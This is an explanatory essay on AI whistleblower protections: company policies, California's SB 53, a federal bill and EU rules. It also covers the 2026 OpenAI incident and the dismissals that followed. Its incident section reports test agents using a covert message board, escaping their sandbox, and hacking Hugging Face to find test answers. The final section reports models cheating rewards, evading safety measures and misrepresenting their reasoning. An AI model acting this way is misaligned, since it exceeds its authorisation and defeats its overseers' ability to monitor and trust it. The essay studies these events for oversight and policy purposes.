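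Confidentiality may also explain the lack of detail, as Platformer acknowledged. But outsiders can't check that explanation, because they can't distinguish an employee who isn't allowed to reveal alarming evidence from one who has none. The independent organisation the letter proposed could examine the evidence in private and report whether it supports the concern.

Neither answer addresses Platformer's other complaint, that such letters say little about what safe development would look like. The thirteen signatories could have described the tests a company ought to run before a release, since no confidentiality agreement prevents a former employee from doing so.

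One of them, William Saunders, gave more specific warnings when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September 2024. Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told the senators that for long periods security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also warned that AI as capable as humans at most paid work might be only a few years away.

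Unlike the forecast, the security claim could be checked by an investigator using access records. Because Saunders described the weaknesses as past and gave no technical details, his testimony was of little use to a thief. It showed that a former employee could give legislators something definite to investigate without publishing anything dangerous, though it did not show that GPT-4 would have been catastrophic in the wrong hands.

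### What the companies had promised by 2026

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy. It replaced the policy with a longer version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its own safety rules. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found in January that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none, though Google has a public code of conduct. Several companies also described their rules in answers collected in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), but outsiders mostly cannot verify these answers. The table combines the published policies with those answers.

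| What the letter asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreements that silence criticism over risks | No non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements | Reports no clauses that could deter safety disclosures | Reports clauses that limit only public disclosure |
| Anonymous channel | Hotline run by the compliance team | Channel for breaches of its safety policy | Reports anonymous channel with technical safeguards |
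| Freedom to go to regulators | Yes, without telling the company | Reports that it protects this | Reports that it protects this |
| Protection for going public when channels fail | Media leaks count as misconduct, with limited exceptions under EU law | Reports broad protection for outside disclosure | Reports broad protection for outside disclosure |

The companies have done more to address the complaint that protections cover only illegal acts than any of the employees' other complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, that their policies cover credible safety concerns even when nobody has broken a specific rule. xAI's policy covered only violations of law. OpenAI's 2026 policy protects anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, which is a far easier test to meet than convincing an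 impartial observer.

OpenAI handles these concerns differently from misconduct, though. The company investigates whether reported fraud happened, but when someone reports a dangerous model, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks the right people had all the information and still decided wrongly may get no ruling on that, whereas an NRC panel would have to consider it. AIWI also found no way to appeal.

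Anonymous reporting is only partly in place. OpenAI promises that it cannot trace people who use its hotline, and Anthropic lists an anonymous channel among three ways for staff to raise safety concerns. Neither company's published account includes an anonymous route to an independent technical organisation, which the letter asked for. AIWI's review of cases also includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security staff had used a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents, to identify who had access to the information. Staff who talk to a reporter instead of using the hotline may therefore be much easier to find.

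The companies have conceded least on public disclosure. When the Future of Life Institute asked whether OpenAI protected disclosures to regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, the company said it fully did, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. In its statement accompanying the 2026 policy, OpenAI keeps the ban on revealing trade secrets, citing national security (OpenAI). Independent evaluators fall awkwardly between regulators and the press. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that contacts with such outside organisations were at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

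Companies can also break all these commitments more easily than employees could break the agreements they replaced. AIWI warns that an internal policy usually gives employees no rights they can enforce in court, since most US technology companies can dismiss staff at will. An OpenAI employee who broke the old exit agreement could have lost a great deal of money, whereas a company that breaks its own whistleblowing policy may damage only its reputation, unless the law requires the same protections.

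## 2025 to 2026: Laws that protect warnings about lawful risks

In 2025 legislators began to put some of these promises into law. They were partly responding to the 2024 letter's complaint that whistleblower law protects people who report crimes but not those who report lawful dangers. California now protects some employees who report lawful dangers, but only for the worst dangers. A bill in the US Congress would go further. The European Union instead extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act.

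A hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco learns that her colleagues are testing a new model that writes and runs code on the company's network for days at a time without monitoring. They have switched off the system that would flag an attempt by the model to leave the test environment, because its alerts were slowing the work down. No law forbids this, and nobody has been harmed. Her manager tells her to drop it. She reports it confidentially to the state's attorney general, and the company fires her.

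### Reports of lawbreaking

California Labor Code *§ 1102.5* lets employees take information to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need "reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation" of a statute or regulation. The section covers employees in every industry. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that it doesn't cover contractors.

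The engineer can't use this section, because she knows that no law forbids the test. If she had good grounds to think the test broke a cybersecurity regulation, she would be protected even if a court later disagreed. So an employee who reasonably but mistakenly thinks the company is breaking the law is better protected than one who understands the law and reports the same danger.

She would also have been better protected in Illinois, which covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. So protecting AI staff who report lawful dangers wouldn't give them special treatment. California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters, had no such protection.

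### California's threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, partly filled that gap. The governor signed it in September 2025. It protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem. A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these requirements:

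1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count.
3. All of that harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

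A model that escapes from an unmonitored test would meet the fourth requirement. The second is harder to meet, because the engineer needs grounds for thinking that an escape could do that much damage. LawAI worries that the threshold is so difficult to calculate that it will deter people from reporting, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short. However, the threshold applies to the size of the harm, so the engineer doesn't have to show that a disaster is likely, only that the risk of one is "material", which the law doesn't define.

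The other requirements exclude several dangers that have nothing to do with uncertainty. The definition doesn't cover a model that helps a criminal shut down hospitals with a cyberattack, because a person is directing the attack. It also doesn't cover a model that gives excellent advice on conventional explosives. The single-incident rule excludes gradual disempowerment, since no single sale or decision causes it.

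The engineer must also be a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She almost certainly qualifies if she works on the safety team, but it is unclear whether she does if she maintains the computers. LawAI thinks a court could read the phrase to include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks.

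Contractors don't qualify, although AI companies often use them to test models. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. In the best-known engineering cases, Applegate worked for a subcontractor of McDonnell Douglas and Boisjoly for a contractor of NASA, so a law that protected only the main organisation's staff would have covered neither.

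### When a company breaks its own promise

SB 53 may help the engineer more by requiring AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If her company has promised in its framework to monitor tests like this one, switching off the monitor breaks state law. She can then report it under § 1102.5 even if she isn't a covered employee, and she doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

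The law thus makes some process failures violations, which an investigator could check against the monitor's records. Its weakness is that the company writes the framework and can promise less, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The duty may have applied to few companies at first. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only developer publicly known to meet both the revenue and computing power thresholds, though larger training runs have probably added others since.

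These large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and show the reports and its responses to officers and directors every quarter. On this point the law goes further than the 2024 letter. But an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

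California protects some warnings but has given no one a nuclear regulator's power to act on them, so the test may continue even if the engineer keeps her job. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change anything.

### The federal bill

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, as well as those who report any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

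The bill doesn't require a minimum number of casualties or specify how the harm must happen. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a superior. No contract, including one like OpenAI's old exit agreement, could waive these rights.

The engineer would probably be protected. She can name the model and the missing safeguard, explain what the model might do without it, and show that her manager refused to act. She would qualify more easily than under SB 53, because she wouldn't need to guess whether the damage might reach $1 billion.

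The words "failure to appropriately respond" could still cause difficulty. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete them. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that the employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. Thiokol, for instance, could have pointed to its O-ring task force.

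The double burden is lighter than it sounds, because the bill also protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a failure to respond to a danger. The more serious problem seems to be that the bill, read literally, might not protect an employee who is the first to notice a danger and tells a manager, because nobody has yet failed to respond. Companies should want to hear that first internal warning most. Deleting the phrase about failure to respond would solve both problems.

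The bill requires less of reports about security. It protects reports of any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, and the whistleblower doesn't have to show a substantial and specific danger. William Saunders' Senate testimony about weak security at OpenAI would have fitted this provision well. If the engineer's unmonitored test also let outsiders copy the model, she could rely on the provision too.

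Staff at independent organizations that test AI companies' models are in a weaker position. Gitau and colleagues point out that they often work under a partnership with the AI company, without an employment or paid contract. The bill would stop the testing organization from punishing its own staff. It apparently wouldn't stop the AI company from ending their access to its models, which may be what they fear most.

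### The European rule

Suppose the engineer works in the company's Paris office instead. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, along with colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in the whistleblower's place.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Someone who has reported to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. This limit is much like the deadline that security researchers set. A whistleblower can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public.

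But the report must concern a breach that has happened or is very likely. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the unmonitored test probably breaches nothing. There could be a breach if the model was already on sale in Europe and the company was neglecting its duty to assess and reduce the model's most serious risks. European law therefore gives the engineer a wider choice of whom to tell than California does, but it probably doesn't protect a warning about this test.

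| | What the employee needs grounds to believe | Who is protected | Is the engineer protected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California § 1102.5 | The employer broke a law or regulation | All employees | No |
| SB 53, danger | One incident could seriously harm over 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | Employees responsible for safety risks | Only if she has such a role and grounds to fear harm on that scale |
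| SB 53, broken framework | The company broke its published safety framework | All employees, through § 1102.5 | Yes, if the framework promised monitoring |
| Federal bill | The company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Employees and contractors, current or former | Probably, if Congress passes it |
| EU directive | Someone breached the AI Act, or very likely will | Workers, contractors and some people close to them | Probably not |

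### Reasonable belief

All of these rules rely on some version of reasonable belief. The employee must actually hold the belief, and a sensible person who knew the same facts must be able to share it, but it doesn't have to be correct.

Under De George's fourth condition, the evidence has to convince an impartial observer that the engineer is right. Here the observer only has to accept that someone could reasonably think so, so disagreement among experts matters less. If well-informed researchers are divided over whether a model could escape from a test, an employee who sides with either group may be reasonable, and a court can protect the employee's warning without deciding which group is right.

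The belief must still concern a "specific" danger, and critics doubt that many AI dangers are specific enough. An employee can rarely say who will be harmed, when, or how. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, think it probably won't protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have relied on the same phrase for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe. One example is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. She cited a parkway where accidents had increased and two officers were often on patrol instead of four, though she couldn't say who would crash there next. After a long legal fight, the board that hears federal employment disputes ordered her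 reinstatement in 2011.

The case is only partly reassuring. The appeals court held in 2008 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. A warning gets no protection if the danger could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions, and it gets less protection if the danger is distant. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction within a decade would be hard to fit into this test, even if he sincerely believes it. Boisjoly's memo would easily fit because it named the joint and his company planned to keep flying.

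The legal meaning of "specific" is close to the specificity that a failure mode gave the engineers, but it doesn't require a broken part. The engineer in San Francisco can point to a particular model on a particular network with a particular safeguard switched off, and the danger exists today. Employees with broader fears would be wise to tie them to a similarly concrete danger. The law for federal employees like Chambers can also protect a disclosure to a newspaper, which the federal AI bill wouldn't do.

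### Thirty whistleblowers

The value of these protections depends on how often employers retaliate. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from two lists, one kept by the Government Accountability Project and one by Wikipedia. They usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, recording dozens of details from interviews and press reports.

Of the 30 whistleblowers studied, 17 (57 percent) clearly suffered retaliation. The record is unclear for three more, so the share could be as high as 67 percent. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half and helped those of at least 17 percent.

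These figures can't be applied directly to AI employees. Even if the cases were a random sample, 17 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent. The lists also favour famous people and include only whistleblowers whose reports eventually had some effect. They leave out employees whose managers quietly dealt with a complaint, which makes retaliation look more common than it is. They also leave out employees who lost their jobs and were never believed, which could make it look less common.

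Only four whistleblowers, or 13 percent, sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker attribute the low number partly to the choice of famous cases, since a named person makes a better news story. The number therefore doesn't show that AI staff don't want anonymous channels.

The most useful finding for legislators is that half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation. A law that protected only reports to the government would leave many people unprotected when they first speak up. SB 53 and the federal bill both cover internal reports, which makes the awkward wording about a failure to respond more regrettable.

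### Proving retaliation

Employers seldom admit that they fired someone for giving a warning. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

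In such disputes, SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the company once the employee shows that the protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The federal bill takes its burden of proof from the law that protects aviation workers who report safety problems. Gitau and colleagues would go further and have courts presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can rebut that presumption.

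None of this helps unless the report was protected. A concern about child safety would rarely meet SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties in a single incident, so someone who raised one would probably need to identify a broken law to be protected.

Winning may not restore what the employee lost, either. The federal bill offers reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, but Gitau and colleagues warn that it doesn't mention equity, and that courts have not settled how to treat shares an employee hasn't fully earned. For someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, whose equity made up most of his family's wealth, double back pay could be a small part of the loss. Employees on work visas have another reason to stay quiet, because the bill doesn't specifically forbid retaliation through their immigration status. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI thinks will not deter a company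 with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

### Trade secrets and meritless claims

Employers have made few public objections to the federal bill. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial resistance from the industry in mid-2025, and Anthropic supported SB 53. But two worries have shaped how people draft these laws.

One concern is that employees will give away valuable secrets. LawAI describes the extreme case, a law so broad that a company could obtain a rival's model by hiring someone who has access to it. Such a law could also protect people who publish details that help attackers. SB 53 and the federal bill avoid this by protecting only reports made to officials or inside the company. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public-records requests.

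That is sensible for details of a method of attack, but too strict for a fact such as the date of a late safety test. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Congress could limit this protection to facts about process, so that technical details would go only to officials.

Even a confidential report carries some legal risk. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence, but LawAI notes that they must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer suspects no violation, so the company might sue her for revealing secrets even if another law barred it from firing her. The federal AI bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so the company could also argue that the bill doesn't protect her if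 she reveals a trade secret. Congress could prevent this by extending the 2016 immunity to reports of danger. Until it does, she can reduce the risk by reporting that the monitor was off without explaining how the model works.

The other worry is meritless claims. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could send a warning and then call the dismissal retaliation. This will sometimes happen, and defending the claim will cost the company money even if it wins. But the employee must have had reasonable grounds for the warning and must show that it contributed to the dismissal. A company with dated records of poor work from before the warning should usually be able to defend itself.

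Agencies face a larger sorting problem. Beri and Baker cite figures showing that the Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Many of the other tips may have been true without leading to a large penalty, and some awards were probably for tips from earlier years, but most tips evidently lead to no reward. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage as long as they rarely lead to penalties. That is right for companies, but an office that receives many weak reports may overlook an urgent one. An AI office would need people who can judge technical claims quickly, and it could advise employees who aren't sure they have reasonable grounds for a report.

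### The federal proposals in December 2026

Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, the day he introduced it. A year later, Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), listed no further action.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, tried a faster route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government, reports that the House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but that a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed by 50 to 46. So by mid-September senators had not had the chance to vote on the amendment. The two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, possibly from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft alone. That draft did not include the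 AI protections, so a negotiator would have to add them.

A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. In August, Sayidali and colleagues welcomed it with some reservations but still considered Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The text of the U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the defence bill that both chambers still had to pass, is dated 8 December. An engineer in San Francisco who reported a lawful danger that week had to rely on SB 53, whose protection depended on her job description and the size of the disaster she feared.

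## 2026: Staff warnings that were followed by incidents

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers.

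Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the New York Times report that revealed the emails on 29 September. The report dates the emails only to "months before" the models got loose, which probably means the spring. The employees told the Times that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The headline's "ignored" is slightly unfair because the executives did reply, though they addressed the schedule and not whether the monitoring was good enough.

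### From the emails to the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. They ran on isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had reduced its usual safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could really do.

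In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared system as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts that decision among several missed chances.

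The agents' activity knocked out the shared system on 4 July. Staff took it offline the next day, closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, apparently looking for answers to their test questions. They got into dozens of servers and copied some private code. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

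Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

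OpenAI published a full technical account on 26 August and wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The account covers the May observation and the June and July alarms, but the employees' emails came to light only when the Times reported on them a month later. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, includes a reply from company spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but that it needed to improve faster.

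### How close this is to Challenger

| | Challenger | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault that staff named | Booster seals that might not work in the cold | Poor monitoring of new models during tests |
| Who heard about it | Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later NASA managers | Top executives |
| Schedule pressure | A launch the next morning | Planned release dates |
| Response | A task force that lacked support, then a launch | No added security measures, according to the employees |
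| Signs of trouble beforehand | Heat damage on seven flights | Unauthorised internet access in May, alarms on 27 June and 5 July |
| What followed | Seven deaths | Break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI, no deaths |

The case most closely resembles Challenger in how information got lost. Some OpenAI responders knew about the message board by 27 June, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not understand that it existed or what it meant, so they repaired the system and resumed testing. Challenger's launch director likewise had never heard that Thiokol's engineers objected.

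The decision on 27 June also resembles what Vaughan found at NASA. Agents had been breaking the rules of their tests since May without doing visible harm, and staff who saw them do it again let the test run. But a month is much shorter than the four years in which NASA got used to damaged seals, and one decision by on-call staff is weak evidence of a habit.

The match is weaker when it comes to naming a specific fault. Boisjoly identified a joint, a mechanism and a likely result, whereas the employees, in their emails as the Times describes them, identified a missing precaution. Nothing in that description suggests that they predicted a break-in. Their complaint about monitoring would have been equally valid even if every agent had behaved perfectly.

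The schedule pressure may not have affected the tests that went wrong, either. The executives were worried about release dates, but a research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in, with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, playing a smaller part. Unlike Thiokol, OpenAI also made real repairs after the outage. Those repairs failed because the agents found a previously unknown weakness.

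Selection is also a problem. Thousands of people work at OpenAI, and some of them must complain about security every month, so a reporter who looks for an ignored warning after any incident has a good chance of finding one. Nobody has counted the warnings that no incident followed, which matter here for the same reason as the flights without O-ring damage.

The two employees' warning was more than a lucky guess, because OpenAI found that the protections on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the company added on 29 October that its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident. OpenAI built those monitors after the incident, so they ought to catch it, and the figure doesn't show how well they would detect something new.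 Still, better monitoring would probably have helped, as the two employees thought. But someone also had to be willing to stop the test, because people had already seen the agents misbehave and let them continue.

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) thinks the story would be the first exhibit in any lawsuit over the agents, and it reminds him of the Ford Pinto. Challenger is a closer comparison, because OpenAI's employees objected, whereas Ford's component engineers approved their designs.

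The emails were internal warnings. The two employees became whistleblowers only when they talked to the Times, after the break-in was over. Boisjoly and Ebeling had done the same with National Public Radio. In both cases the public learned why an earlier warning had failed, but too late to prevent the incident.

### What the break-in confirms

The break-in at Hugging Face killed no one, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The incident confirmed a warning that OpenAI was testing powerful models without watching them closely enough. The warning that AI may cause human extinction is a different claim, and supporting it takes much more evidence than this one incident.

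The attack on Hugging Face gives that claim some support. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded it was as much a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions, as of security. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. People who worry about losing control of AI had predicted this. But a sceptic can fairly answer that OpenAI had given these agents the task of breaking into software, and that they attacked the wrong target.

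If a break-in like this is, say, twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, it would raise the 2023 sceptics' median estimate from 0.12 to about 0.24 percent and the worried group's from 20 to about 33 percent. The two medians would still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, two days after the Times story, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Times had not named the two employees who sent the emails, and OpenAI's public reasons for the dismissals did not mention the emails. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in as an independent evaluator. METR published its own findings with Redwood Research, another AI safety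 organisation.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's 9 October statement that they had "violated clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but gave no details. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

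Korbak, Wang and Balesni had answered the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and each gave a different account.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In the letter the three maintain that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
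- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Koch and his co-authors quote him as having heard that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations."
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

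The three also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argued that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

OpenAI also suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Constantin reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found messages set to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Such messages are weak evidence of leaking, since many people who work around security also use them for privacy, but once deleted they can't clear the researchers either.

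Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. The company might have been strict about information in October because of this, but the arrest is not evidence about what these three people did.

An outsider can't tell who is right based on what both sides have published, and both could be partly right. If OpenAI was writing its rules during the investigation, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still crossed a line that a manager thought was clear. But OpenAI is better able to settle the matter, because it holds the policies and the results of its investigation. It may have good reasons not to publish a personnel file, but it could show the file to an outside reviewer whom the researchers also accept.

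### Whether they were whistleblowers

Critics called the three researchers whistleblowers the day the news broke, and Common Dreams used the word in its headline, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). Koch and his co-authors, who help AI employees speak out, also treat them as whistleblowers. The researchers don't use the word in their letter, and it fits their own account poorly.

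To the extent that their account is true, Korbak, Balesni and Wang were not whistleblowers. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. If so, he was doing what OpenAI had asked him to do, within the normal chain of command, whereas a whistleblower goes outside it. Balesni says much the same about his talks with other companies, and Wang describes an accident with an inbox.

OpenAI's account doesn't make them whistleblowers either. If Korbak told METR more than he should have, whether that was whistleblowing would depend on what he disclosed. Revealing an unreported danger would count, but sharing a model design for a technical discussion probably wouldn't, even if the recipient worked on safety. OpenAI hasn't said what information it means.

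The three could still have suffered retaliation. A company can punish people for being inconvenient even if they disclosed nothing, and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. But the distinction matters in law, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. An employee who answers an evaluator honestly may have less protection than one who reports the company to the attorney general.

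That is a serious gap, because evaluators depend on such conversations. An evaluator who sees only what managers have approved could end up in the position of NASA headquarters in 1985, which had written conclusions on the O-rings that left out the effect of cold. In September, Sam Altman had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise of such access and to set out in writing how staff may work with outside organisations. Written rules would help OpenAI too, because a dismissal is much easier to justify under a rule that everyone could read.

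The researchers' main complaint is that the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Wang wrote that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why." Nobody can measure this fear directly, because people who decide to keep quiet don't announce it. Within two months, though, more than two dozen people were talking to a reporter about the safety of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fear hasn't silenced everyone, but it may have pushed some people from talking openly with evaluators to talking anonymously with journalists. That would be worse for both OpenAI and the public, because journalists can do less with technical details than evaluators can and are more likely to publish them.

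### Congress asks

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. Constantin quotes their concern about OpenAI's decision "to fire apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

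"Apparent" is a sensible word, given how little anyone outside OpenAI knows. Casar had written to OpenAI about the break-in over the summer, and in their most pointed passage, about the emails, the lawmakers complained that its reply of 31 August did not mention the employees' warnings. By then OpenAI had published a long and fairly candid technical report on what its agents and security staff had done, but the public learned what its executives had heard beforehand only because employees talked to a newspaper.

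Individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter. Alabama's attorney general had more power, and sent OpenAI a subpoena over the break-in in August. In 1976, a committee of reactor experts examined the General Electric engineers' claims. The government had no equivalent committee for AI, so the lawmakers had to ask OpenAI to explain itself.

### The fears of November

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and gave two main reasons.

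1. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests. As the models get more capable, they also get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safety measures.
2. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. The most advanced models show less of that reasoning, and some have given misleading accounts of it.

Some of Mills's sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve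 security.

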